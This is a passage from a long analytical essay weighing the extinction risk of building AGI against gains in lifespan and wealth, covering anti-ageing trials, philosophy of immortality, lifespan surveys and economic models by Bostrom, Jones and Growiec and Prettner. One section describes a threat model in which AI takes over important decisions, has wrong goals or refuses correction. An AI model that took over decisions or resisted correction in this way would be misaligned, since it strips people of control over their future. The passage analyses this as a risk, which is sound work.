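A treatment that passed its trials would have to reach billions of people. A cheap daily pill might spread quickly. Gene therapy would need factories to make it, specialists to give it and years of check-ups. AGI could help with much of this if it also ran factories and robots, as Binder expects. Governments would still have to approve the treatment, and somebody would have to pay for it.

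### First attempts in people

In September 2026 Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. Phase 3 is the last large test before approval, which the trial's lead investigator expects in three to four years if all goes well. The drug would be valuable to people with lung scarring, but it is a conventional treatment for one disease and would add very little to average life expectancy.

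Researchers have also tried to reverse cell aging in patients. Park (2026) recounts in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* that the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka received a Nobel Prize in 2012 for using four genes to return adult cells to an embryo-like state. Such cells can become any cell in the body, but they no longer do their old job, which would be disastrous inside a working organ. Partial reprogramming stops the process early, in the hope that an old nerve cell will work like a young one and still be a nerve cell.

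Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, is testing this on damaged optic nerves. The treatment leaves out one of Yamanaka's four genes, which is closely linked to cell growth. A doctor injects a modified virus carrying the other three into one eye, and the patient takes a common antibiotic for eight weeks to switch them on. Sinclair's team reported in 2020 that the method made damaged nerve fibres regrow in mice and improved the sight of old mice.

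Life Biosciences (2026) announced in June that the first person had received the treatment, called ER-100. In October it reported on three patients with glaucoma, a disease that destroys the optic nerve. After 56 days, two of them could see fainter lights than before at 28% or more of the points tested, and none of the three had a serious side effect, according to DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026).

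These results are encouraging about safety, but they are weak evidence that the treatment works. The trial has no control group, the test depends on the patient's attention, and people can do better just because they have taken it before. The company has not published full maps of the patients' vision or their results on an ordinary eye chart. The next group will receive three times the dose. The trial will treat at most 18 people, yet the follow-up is due to last until 2032.

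The eye is also one of the easiest places to start, because doctors can treat it separately and measure the result. Rejuvenating a whole body would mean changing many kinds of cell by the right amount without causing cancer. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a researcher who studies the biology of cancer cells, doubts that reprogramming or any other leading proposal will let people live as long as they like. It argues that the parts of the body depend on one another so closely that holding back ageing without serious side effects would be extremely hard. That is a reason to expect slow progress, though a very large number of very capable researchers might eventually master this kind of complexity.

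### Whether it takes AGI

Neither of these treatments needed AGI. Human researchers discovered reprogramming, and the AI that helped to find rentosertib was far less capable than AGI would be. If specialised tools and today's general models could do the remaining research, people could have longer lives without the risks of AGI.

Amodei would probably answer that such tools help with only part of a biologist's work. He treats AlphaFold as only a proof of principle, from "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". He may be underrating the tools when it comes to curing individual diseases. He is more likely to be right about reversing ageing, because nobody yet knows which changes in the body to target, and finding out will take many discoveries that no existing tool was built to make.

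But slow trials and distribution would also delay treatments developed with AGI, which narrows its relative lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers with specialised tools would take 30 years to learn how to reverse ageing, AGI would take three, and testing and distribution would take another 20 either way. People would then have the treatment in 23 years with AGI and in 50 without it.

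AGI would then save only the people who would otherwise have died between those two dates. In Bostrom's choice between launching AGI now and never launching it, the highest acceptable extinction risk would fall from 97% to 69% if people could get the same 1,400-year lives by other means in 50 years, and to 45% if they could get them in 25.

The effect on how long to wait is smaller. Suppose there were a 5% chance each year of such a treatment arriving without AGI, and safety work removed a tenth of the risk from AI each year. In Bostrom's timing model, it would then be best to launch when the risk had fallen to about 13.5%, rather than 18.6%. Someone who started from a risk of 50% would wait about twelve and a half years instead of nine.

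The time between the launch of AGI and a finished treatment also affects who loses most from delaying AGI. Under the table's assumptions, if that gap lasted 20 years, someone aged 40 at launch would have a 90% chance of living to receive the treatment, compared with 54% for a 60-year-old and 3% for an 80-year-old. Delaying AGI by one year would lower the 60-year-old's chance by about 3.5 percentage points and the other two people's chances by about one point each. Bostrom stresses that the old and the gravely ill have the least time left. But unless early cures kept them alive until rejuvenation arrived, the oldest people would face the full risk of a launch for a very small chance of a much longer life.

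Governments could shorten that gap now by paying for the long trials needed to establish a trustworthy measure of ageing. Treatments would then reach patients sooner, whoever discovered them, and people would lose less by waiting longer for AGI to become safe.

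## Whether a very long life would be good

In Bostrom's models, centuries of extra life are an enormous benefit. Some philosophers think such a long life would eventually become unbearable, and others think it would add little to an ordinary one. Many people also say they wouldn't want to live that long, even if they could stay healthy.

### What death takes away

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death can't harm anyone, because it hasn't happened while we exist, and once it has, we no longer exist. The usual reply, known as the deprivation account, is that death harms people by depriving them of the good things that more life would have brought. On this account, the loss is the value of the life they would otherwise have had minus the value of the life they did have. *Death's Distinctive Harm* reports a consensus on the deprivation account.

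A life could also have been longer by starting earlier, yet hardly anyone minds having been born too late, a puzzle discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002). Perhaps people care more about good things to come than about those they missed.

If the deprivation account is right, how bad a death is depends on the life the person would otherwise have had, and age matters only indirectly. A frail 90-year-old who dies today may lose three or four years, much of them in poor health. If medicine could have made her young again, the same death would deprive her of centuries. At the constant risk of death Bostrom assumes, a person aged 900 can expect another 1,400 years, just like a person aged 20. Deaths would be much rarer, but each would be a far greater loss, since even dying at 900 would take away more than twenty times as many years as dying at 20 does now.

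A longer life is better only if the added years are good. If the extra centuries would be empty or miserable, a person loses nothing worth having by dying before them. Thomas Nagel holds that death is an evil whenever it comes. Bernard Williams thought that dying young is a misfortune, but that it is good that we are not immortal.

### The tedium of immortality

Williams argued for this in his 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case*, named after a play and an opera about a woman called Elina Makropulos. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Would Immortality Be Desirable?* (2012) summarises the story. At 42, Elina receives an elixir that keeps her at that age for 300 years. When it wears off she can take it again, but she is so bored that she chooses to die.

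Williams starts from the reasons people have to go on living. People have some desires only on the assumption that they will be alive. A hungry man wants lunch, for example, but he doesn't stay alive to eat it. Other desires, such as wanting to see a child grow up or to finish a book, give people a reason to stay alive. Williams calls these desires categorical, and he asks what would happen to them in a life without end.

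If Elina's character stays the same, only a limited range of things can matter to her, and in endless time she will do them all until none matters any more. If her character keeps changing so that she always finds new things to want, she may never be bored, but the woman alive in ten thousand years will care about nothing that Elina cares about now. Elina then has little more reason to look forward to that woman's life than to a stranger's.

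John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures exhaust themselves while others are repeatable. A man who climbs a mountain to prove that he can may never want to climb it again, but people go back to good food, music and sex all their lives. They would tire of these pleasures if they had them all day, so the pleasures need suitable spacing, according to a summary of Fischer's argument in Against Professional Philosophy (2020). With that spacing, Fischer sees no reason why people should ever stop enjoying them.

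This answers the claim that endless life must be boring, but not the whole of Williams's argument, because a repeatable pleasure may not be a reason to stay alive. A better reply is that some categorical desires never run out. *Is Immortality Desirable?* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works and might never finish. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) also separates desires for one's own experiences from desires about other people. A mother can keep wanting her children to flourish without having new experiences herself.

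Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion. Some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

The problem of changing character is harder to dismiss, though it is less alarming than Williams suggested. Most adults share few interests with the five-year-olds they once were, and nobody thinks those children lost out by growing up. But people may well care less about a very distant and very different future self. Suppose a person's concern for her future self halved with every century. Bostrom's 1,400 years would then count as about 130, and the 40 years people can expect today as about 31. The longer life would be worth roughly four times as much, instead of 35 times.

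### A thousand years with a way out

Williams's general argument applies only to an endless life, because a limited range of interests must run out only if time is endless. People would still be mortal even if every disease were cured, as Steele (2026) points out in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*. If it takes ten years to master a profession or an instrument, a person could master about a hundred of them in 1,000 years, which is not obviously too many.

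Elina, however, is only 342 when she gives up. According to an essay published by IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that Williams's examples are not really about immortality. If they prove anything, it applies to long mortal lives too. But Elina is a character in a play, and no real person has lived past 122. She also outlives the people she loves, which wouldn't happen if everyone lived as long as she did.

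Being able to end a long life makes a great difference to Gorman's bet. A person who chose an endless life with no way out, and then came to hate it, would suffer forever. Elina, by contrast, has 300 extra years and then declines the next dose. If people had to repeat rejuvenation every twenty years or so, anyone who had had enough could skip the next treatment and age normally. Some difficulties would remain, because depression can make people feel finished with life when they aren't, and families might press them to continue or to stop. But the risk of boredom is a poor reason to refuse 1,000 years of life that one can end at any time.

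### The full cup

A person can also doubt the value of long lives without thinking they would be tedious. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little, just as there is no point in pouring more into a full cup. He distinguishes this from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which gives priority to patients who haven't yet had a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years, but on the full cup view, living much past 70 would still add little.

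The full cup view would greatly weaken the case for AGI. With the death rates of the simple ageing model used earlier, a 30-year-old can expect to live about 37 of the 40 years before she turns 70. A successful AGI would raise that to a little over 39. If years after 70 counted for nothing and life got no better, she should accept a risk of at most about 6%, instead of about 97%, when choosing between launching now and never launching. People over 70 would have little to gain or lose. Bostrom agrees that anyone who holds this view should want AGI to come much later, especially if they also give priority to the worst off, who on this view are the young.

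Bostrom answers that people who hold this view confuse age with the ills of age. Old people today often face illness, pain, loneliness and the prospect of more of the same, so extra years may understandably seem unattractive. He sees no reason why a year should be worth less because seventy others came before it, if the person living it had a young body, living friends and a much richer world to explore.

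He adds that even now, most very old people value their remaining time highly. In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) asked 414 patients at four American medical centres how much of a year in their present health they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds (68.6%) would give up at most one month, although only 31% rated their quality of life as very good or excellent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, 41% would give up no time at all.

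On average, the patients valued a year in their present health as much as 9.7 months in excellent health, but 6% would have traded the year for two weeks or less. The relatives and others who made decisions for them often guessed wrong, and one in five thought the patient would give up at least three months more than the patient would. The survivors were willing to give up even less time when asked again a year later.

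These results count against the idea that people over 80 have little left to live for, but they don't fit Bostrom's explanation very well. If illness made late years unattractive, sick patients should have been eager to trade time for health, and most were not. Tsevat suggested that they had adapted to their condition. The people who confuse old age with its ills may be mainly younger people who haven't experienced it. The patients also compared years at the same age, so their answers can't show whether a year at 85 is worth as much to someone as a year at 40.

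Other old people have been more willing to trade time for health. *Trading years for perfect health* (Ayalon and King-Kallimanis, 2010) found that people in a national sample of older Americans valued ten years in imperfect health at 6.86 years in perfect health. They would thus give up 31% of their time, compared with 19% for Tsevat's patients.

The strongest reason to reject the full cup view is that nothing happens at 70 to make good years stop being good. A healthy woman of 71 who is learning Italian and helping to raise her grandchildren loses a great deal if she dies. It is more plausible that each extra year adds slightly less than the one before, and Bostrom's models can already include this.

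### Rulers, fortunes and children

Very long lives could be good for the people who live them but bad for everyone else. Stalin, Mao and Franco all ruled until they died, at 74, 82 and 82. With rejuvenation they might have ruled for centuries, and an army of obedient machines would make such rulers even harder to remove. Democracies can replace their leaders through elections and term limits, and could set fixed terms for judges and others who now serve for life. People living under a dictator have no such remedy, which makes the risk of longer dictatorships the most serious social objection.

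Opinions might also become entrenched. Elon Musk has argued that longer lives would make society stagnate because old people don't change their minds. The journalist Peter Clarke, writing in Merion West, thinks this is largely true of the elderly today but still favours extending life. In a stable population with Bostrom's death rate, 93% of people would be over 100 and 1.4% would be under 20, compared with about a third under 20 today, so new generations would have very little influence.

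But people do sometimes change their minds. American support for same-sex marriage rose from about a quarter in the mid-1990s to about 70% in the early 2020s, much too fast for deaths and births alone to explain. Some of the rigidity of old age may also come from ageing brains, in which case rejuvenation would reduce it, though nobody knows by how much.

Another common worry is overpopulation. Bennett (2026), in *We could soon radically extend the human lifespan. Here's why we shouldn't*, replies that birth rates tend to fall as people live longer, and that populations in many rich countries have stopped growing or begun to shrink. That is true, but those populations have levelled off partly because old people die. If almost nobody died, couples who had two children each would add a generation as large as their own about every thirty years. But if they had one child each, every generation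 would be half the size of the one before, and all later generations combined would never outnumber the first.

Long lives therefore need not overcrowd the Earth, but children would become rare. A stable population of eight billion people living 1,400 years on average would have only about six million births a year, compared with roughly 130 million now. According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, the philosopher John Harris thinks that delaying a death is the same as saving a life, so there is a duty to extend life, and that it may be better to limit births than lifespans. The article also describes an unpublished survey of 198 British people, in which 69% preferred a world of two million people living 100 years to one of 64 million living 75. This preference for fewer, longer lives weakened when the imagined lifespans exceeded 150 years.

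In Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond*, a 2013 survey, 79% of Americans thought everyone who wants life-extending treatments should be able to get them, but 66% thought only the wealthy would. Long lives could also widen the gap between rich and poor by giving fortunes more time to grow. At 3% a year, $1 million becomes $19 million in a century and about $7 billion in three centuries.

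These are good reasons to tax large fortunes and pay for treatment with public funds, but weaker reasons to withhold treatment from everyone. If it were withheld, the poor would still die at the same age as they do now, and rich families can already pass on wealth for generations. The danger is greatest at the beginning, when a small group might have both the treatment and enough power to keep it from others.

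Pensions would have to change too, because no present system could support people who stopped work at 67 and lived to 1,000. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports that only 16% of 1,000 Americans surveyed would delay retirement in return for ten more healthy years. If machines did nearly all the work, though, people wouldn't need to earn their retirement, but they would need other ways to fill their time.

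### Life without useful work

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about this problem. Bostrom supposes that people build superintelligence safely, govern it well and use it wisely. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that most earlier utopias were "shallow" because people in them still faced scarcity, sickness and death but dealt with them better. In a deep utopia, those problems are gone, and so is any need for human effort. Bostrom calls this condition "post-instrumentality".

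According to *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024), AI could displace far more than paid work, because it could do almost anything better than we could, including the things we do to enrich our own lives. People now exercise to get fit and study to gain knowledge. If a machine could give them fitness and knowledge directly, their only reason to exercise or study would be pleasure.

The same technology might remove boredom by altering the brain, but whether that answers Williams's argument depends on what makes a life good. The writer Chace cites an example Bostrom takes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. A character called Peer has rewired his mind to delight in carving chair legs, and he still enjoys it after making hundreds of thousands of them. His life is very boring, though he doesn't feel bored. Someone who thinks a good life is simply one that feels good will see nothing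 wrong with it. Someone who thinks people need things that are really worth doing will think the technology has only hidden Williams's problem.

AGI also weakens one of the replies to Williams. It would have answered most of the endlessly curious scientist's questions before she could. She could still enjoy learning the answers, as students enjoy centuries-old proofs, but she could rarely be the first to discover anything. Love and friendship would be less affected, because friends want one another's company and not just the most capable helper.

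Bostrom is optimistic overall, and thinks great pleasure and other goods might make up for a loss of meaning. The more years people would gain from AGI, the less that loss matters to the decision about building it. If life after AGI were only half as good as life now but lasted 1,400 years, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between building AGI now and never building it would fall only from 97% to 94%. If AGI added just 20 years to the 40 people already expect, and life after it were half as good, no risk would be acceptable.

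### What people say they want

People's answers about living longer depend heavily on what a survey promises them about health. For *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91* (2025), Pew Research Center asked 8,750 American adults, "If you had a choice, what age would you want to live until?" and promised nothing about health. In 2013 Pew asked whether people would want treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120, and deliberately left it vague how healthy they would be.

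Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, suspected that people were imagining extra decades of frailty. They offered 1,000 Americans a choice of living to 85, to 120, to 150 or indefinitely. Each person answered once on the promise of a youthful mind and body, and again on the promise of only one of the two. Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, asked 2,003 adults in Singapore how long they would want to live if they could keep their best physical and mental health for ever. YouGov put similar questions to people in Britain in 2018, and again in a separate study of attitudes to death, *Will it be possible to live forever?*

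| Survey | Promise about health | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 | None | 56% would refuse treatment to live to 120 or more |
| United States, 2025 | None | The average desired age is 91, and 29% want to reach 100 |
| United States, 2016 | Youthful mind or youthful body, not both | 65% choose 85 |
| United States, 2016 | Youthful mind and body | 80% choose 120 or more, including 42% who choose an unlimited life |
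| Singapore, 2026 | Best physical and mental health for ever | About 65% want to live to between 60 and 90, and about 8% beyond 120 |
| Britain, 2018 | No ageing, good physical and mental health | 40% don't want to pass 100, and 17% want to live for ever |
| Britain, study of attitudes to death | No ageing, body at the age one prefers, mind intact | 41% want to live for ever, and 42% don't |

A promise of health clearly makes long lives more attractive, but probably by less than the main American result suggests. Donner and colleagues offered no lifespan shorter than 85 years, and people who answered all the versions could see what was changing between them. When Donner and colleagues asked 1,500 other people a similar question, promising good health raised the share who wanted to reach 120 from 57% to 74%. In Singapore, most people chose an ordinary lifespan even with perfect health, which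 Rosenthal and colleagues think may reflect culture. In the British results, far more people chose to live for ever when the only other option was not to than when they could also pick a length in between.

Opinions about the effect on society are mixed too. In McKeever's survey, 41% thought society would benefit if people could live beyond 150, and a quarter disagreed. ФОМ's *Увеличение продолжительности жизни*, a Russian poll from July 2026, found that 68% either saw no advantage in living to 120 or 150 or gave no answer.

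People may also be poor judges of what they will want later. In McKeever's survey, 64% of adults said they would accept a shorter life to avoid physical and mental decline. Most of Tsevat's patients were over 80, in hospital and already living with some decline. They would not give up more than a month of their next year to be rid of it.

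## How much risk of extinction the gains could justify

Bostrom's models weigh the risk of extinction mainly against extra years of life. Economists have started from income instead. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth, and how the answer changes if AI also lengthens lives. An economics journal published the final version as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Jones made up some of his numbers, including the yearly risk. He uses the models to find out which assumptions matter, and doesn't think they can settle whether to stop AI.

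### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simplest model, a social planner decides how long to run an advanced AI before switching it off. The planner is an imaginary decision-maker who wants to make everyone's total well-being as large as possible. Each year of running the AI raises consumption at a rate g and carries a risk δ of extinction. To keep things simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount every year. The planner should stop when

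value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = g/δ.

In the United States today, the left side is about 6. Government agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they write safety rules, based on how much people will pay to avoid small risks. For example, someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death values her life at $10 million. A typical 40-year-old has 40 years left, so this comes to $250,000 per year of life, about six times the $40,000 that Jones gives for yearly consumption per person.

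Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Running it for another year raises consumption in every future year by 10%. It also adds a 1% chance of losing all those years, which is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption in each of them. The gain is larger than the loss, so the planner should go ahead. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12%, and the planner should never switch the AI on.

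Even at 1%, the planner should stop eventually, because richer people have more to lose and less use for extra money. How soon depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, γ. (Bostrom uses γ for how quickly extra years lose value, but here it applies to consumption.) When γ is 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of income is worth the same. When γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

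If c is consumption relative to today's, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c with log utility and 7c − 1 when γ is 2. Both equal 6 today and must reach 10 before the planner stops. That happens when consumption is about 55 times today's level with log utility, but only 57% above it when γ is 2.

| Risk aversion (γ) | How long to run the AI at a 1% yearly risk | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
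|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

At a 2% yearly risk, the planner would not run the AI at all in any row. But this result depends heavily on how much a year of life is worth relative to consumption. In a later paper Jones puts American consumption at $56,000 a person, which would make a year of life worth about 4.5 years' consumption instead of 6. A planner with log utility would then run the AI for just over five years even at the 2% risk, and accept a 10% chance of extinction. When γ is 2, the planner would run it for less than a year. At this level of consumption, a life would have to be worth about $13.4 million to restore the original result.

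The simple model also assumes that incomes don't grow unless the AI is running. Tom Houlden drops that assumption in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024). He lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. For a planner whose utility is very close to logarithmic, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from 31% to 14%.

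### Why unlimited wealth adds so little

In Jones's second model, a planner makes a single choice between adopting AI and never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so people live for 100 years on average. With AI, everyone may die at once. If they don't, consumption grows by 10% a year or, in the most extreme case, becomes infinite immediately. The planner discounts future well-being by 1% a year, after allowing for births.

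When γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good a year of life can be, however rich a person gets, so even infinite consumption justifies only a limited risk of extinction. If a year of average American life today scores 6 and γ is 2, the ceiling is 7, so unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better. If incomes would otherwise stand still, the planner would accept a risk of up to one in seven for unlimited wealth. But ordinary growth would bring roughly half of that gain anyway, which lowers the limit to 7%. When γ is 3, the limit is 2.6%.

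Log utility has no ceiling, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt log utility when the gains are extreme. But it doesn't show that the ceiling is as low as a sixth above an ordinary American life. Jones gets that figure by fitting a formula to people's choices at today's incomes and applying it to incomes nobody has ever had.

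New products may also raise the ceiling, according to an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that Houlden mentions. A king with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics. If AI invented things that made each year of life twice as good as today's, the highest acceptable risk in Jones's second model would be about 46%, even if nobody lived any longer. So the model gives a strong reason not to risk much for more of what money already buys, but it can't be used to predict how much better life could become.

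### What changes when people live longer

Jones then supposes that AI also halves the death rate, so people live 200 years on average. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. Jones doesn't report the column for longer lives alone, but it follows from his formula if growth stays at 2%.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth alone | Longer lives alone | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
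|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 28% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 26% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 25% | 27% | 27% |

A cautious planner who would refuse a 5% risk of extinction for greater wealth would accept about 25% for longer lives. Jones explains that extra years are "in the same units" as the lives put at risk. Additional wealth is worth less to people who already have more, as a second car is worth less than the first, but in this model a person's 150th year is worth as much as her 50th, except that later years are discounted.

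The 25% figure assumes a death rate of 1% and a discount rate of 1%, which make a person's expected future worth 1/0.02, or 50 present years. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain.

For anyone who is cautious about income, then, the case for accepting a high risk rests mainly on radical life extension. With 10% growth and only the roughly 17 years of life that curing every ageing-related disease would add, the highest acceptable risk would be 12% if γ is 2 and 9% if γ is 3.

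Much longer lives raise the limit less than one might expect. With infinite consumption, a planner with a γ of 2 would accept a risk of about 50% if people lived for 1,400 years and 54% if they never died. Bostrom's figure of 97% is much higher mainly because he starts from 40 remaining years instead of 100 and doesn't discount the future in his simplest model.

### If the planner can wait

All these limits assume that AI is built either now or never. Jones acknowledges that delaying AI while safety research lowers the risk may be best, and allowing for delay changes his results a lot. The planner with a γ of 2 would accept a 30% risk for infinite consumption and halved mortality. But if she could wait, and waiting removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, she should do so until the risk had fallen to about 5%. Starting from 20%, that would take twelve and a half years. If AI brought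 infinite consumption but did not lengthen lives, she should wait about 25 years, until the risk was 1.4%.

A cautious planner has less to gain from growth, so she can be more patient. Houlden's first results seemed to suggest the opposite. He considered AI that raised growth to 30% a year and carried a yearly extinction risk of 1%, and asked whether a six-month pause would be worthwhile if it cut that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helped only when extra income kept much of its value and either the future was discounted lightly or the risk fell to 0.9%. Otherwise it did harm. In the best case, it raised the value of the future by 3.27%.

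He then let the planner choose the length of the pause, and found that planners for whom extra income quickly loses value should usually not pause at all. In August 2025 he announced an error in this calculation. His program had found a choice that was better than similar ones but missed better choices further away. The corrected program finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed, so the original table is not evidence that cautious people should reject a pause. The error did not affect his results on how long to run the AI or on the six-month pause.

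### Where death belongs on the scale

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far stricter conclusion. They study transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, and divide the future into scenarios according to four questions. Does such AI arrive? Does it take over the important decisions? Are its goals wrong from the start? And if they are right at first, will it refuse correction when circumstances change? If p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of answering yes to each, then

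P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

In Growiec and Prettner's analysis, setting every probability at 50% gives a P(doom) of 19%, which includes permanent disempowerment. The good outcomes are a world without transformative AI, one where people keep control of it and growth rises moderately, and a "cornucopia" in which a well-meaning AI runs everything. They think explosive growth is possible only if AI takes over, because human decisions would otherwise slow the economy down.

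In their main case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The planner should develop it only under these conditions:

| How extinction could happen | When the planner should accept it |
|---|---|
| Immediately, if the AI's goals are wrong | The risk is below 0.28% |
| With certainty, at a known later date | It is at least 196 years away |
| After 50 years, if the AI can't be corrected (plus a 0.003% immediate risk) | The risk of such an AI is below 1.2% |
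| At any time, with a risk that keeps rising as people grow richer | Never |

(One sentence of the paper gives the first limit as 0.0028%, but its own table and summary confirm 0.28%.)

The limit of 0.28% is so low mainly because the model assumes a life is worth so much. Jones gives death a value of zero, as do Growiec and Prettner. That is harmless by itself, because any scale needs a zero, but the result depends on how far above zero an ordinary life is. Jones estimates this from what people pay to avoid small risks. Growiec and Prettner instead assume that life is worth nothing at the lowest level of consumption a person can survive on. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which would mean a person could survive on roughly a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model.

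If a year of life is worth six years' consumption and everything else stays the same, the limit rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% figure is therefore weak evidence that people should reject a 1% or 5% risk. Jones's value at least comes from choices people make, although those choices involve tiny risks to one person at a time, and people may feel very differently about a large risk to everyone.

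The limit of 196 years comes instead from the discount rate. At 3%, everything after 196 years makes up only about 0.28% of the value of the future. The planner who refuses a 0.3% risk of extinction today would therefore accept certain extinction in 200 years in exchange for faster growth. Few people would agree, which suggests that a 3% discount rate is a poor guide to how bad extinction would be.

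### What safety is worth

Growiec and Prettner also estimate that, with log utility, the planner would give up as much as 87.5% of consumption every year for ever to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction from AI. Because people would be growing richer by 30% a year, this would set them back only about seven years.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) gives a simpler estimate. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 per person a year. Jones points out that during the COVID pandemic the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, by giving up economic activity, to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He admits that the country may not have chosen the right amount.

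It would be worth paying the $100,000 to remove the whole risk, but money might remove only part of it. In his main case, Jones assumes that people will face a 1% risk in ten years' time, that half of it is unavoidable, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. He concludes that people should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year until then, even if they care nothing for future generations. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

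These recommendations don't follow from his assumptions. In the main case, spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that is worth $25,000 a person, but it costs $85,000. Even the first dollars spent, which reduce risk the most, return only about 40 cents each. The model's result still favors spending because its units are inconsistent. It measures the value of life in years of consumption, but counts ten years of spending as if they cost the same as one.

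With this corrected, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the starting risk is above about 2.4%. Spending a lot can still be right if the danger is greater than Jones assumed. At a 5% risk, the best amount in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year.

The estimate of $100,000 doesn't depend on the faulty part of the model. By that estimate, spending 1% of GDP on safety for ten years, which would cost each American about $8,500, is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. Nobody knows how much the spending would lower the risk, and Jones's figure for its effectiveness is a guess. The first few billion dollars would presumably reduce the risk much more than the last few billion.

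### Future generations and longer lives

Jones's spending model leaves out future generations by default. In one version, he adds as many future people as there are people now and values each future life at twice the remaining life of a present adult. That triples what is at stake and, in the corrected model, lowers the risk at which spending becomes worthwhile from 2.4% to about 0.8%.

The 2023 paper does count people who are not yet born, but discounts their well-being. With a γ of 2, Jones finds that discounting less lowers the highest risk worth accepting for infinite consumption alone from 7% to 3%, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. But if AI also halves mortality, discounting less raises the limit from 30% to 91%.

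The 91% figure in the second result depends more on population growth than on the value of living to 200. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so halving the death rate makes the population grow faster forever. With so little discounting, the extra people make the future about eleven times as valuable, so a one in eleven chance of it, which means a 91% risk of extinction, is as good as the future without AI. The result therefore doesn't show that people who care most about the future should take the greatest risks for longer lives.

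Jones also gives an example without endless population growth. If births per year stay constant and everyone lives twice as long, the population doubles, and maximizing the undiscounted total of everyone's well-being would justify an extinction risk of up to 50%. But if long-lived people had so few children that the population stayed the same size, doubling lifespans would add no years of life in total. A planner who counted every year of life equally, whoever lived it, would then accept no risk for longer lives.

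Life extension is therefore a much weaker reason to risk extinction on the impersonal view than it is for people now alive, unless it also increases the population. Someone could still think one life of 200 years is better than two of 100, perhaps because each death is a loss in itself, but Jones's model doesn't account for this. Like Bostrom's models, it also treats a 10% risk of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of humanity, though Jones acknowledges that his limits could be lower if people see the two differently.

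### One planner for everyone

A model with a single planner also leaves out how much people's interests differ. A year of life is worth six times annual consumption to the average American, but someone poorer has more to gain from growth. In the simple model with a γ of 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 times annual consumption to a person who consumes half the American average. At a yearly extinction risk of 2%, the average American would never switch the AI on, while the poorer person would run it for about five years and accept a 10% chance that everyone dies. Each would be choosing sensibly for herself, but a single decision about the AI would affect them both.

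Attitudes to risk also differ. Growiec and Prettner consider a γ of 1.5 realistic for most people, but expect the decision to be made by a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, who seem to them unusually willing to take risks and may feel forced to by competition. In Jones's simple model, with a yearly extinction risk of 1%, a leader with log utility would accept a total risk of one in three, whereas someone with a γ of 2 would accept only 4%.

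## Whether a settled universe would be good, and who would live in it

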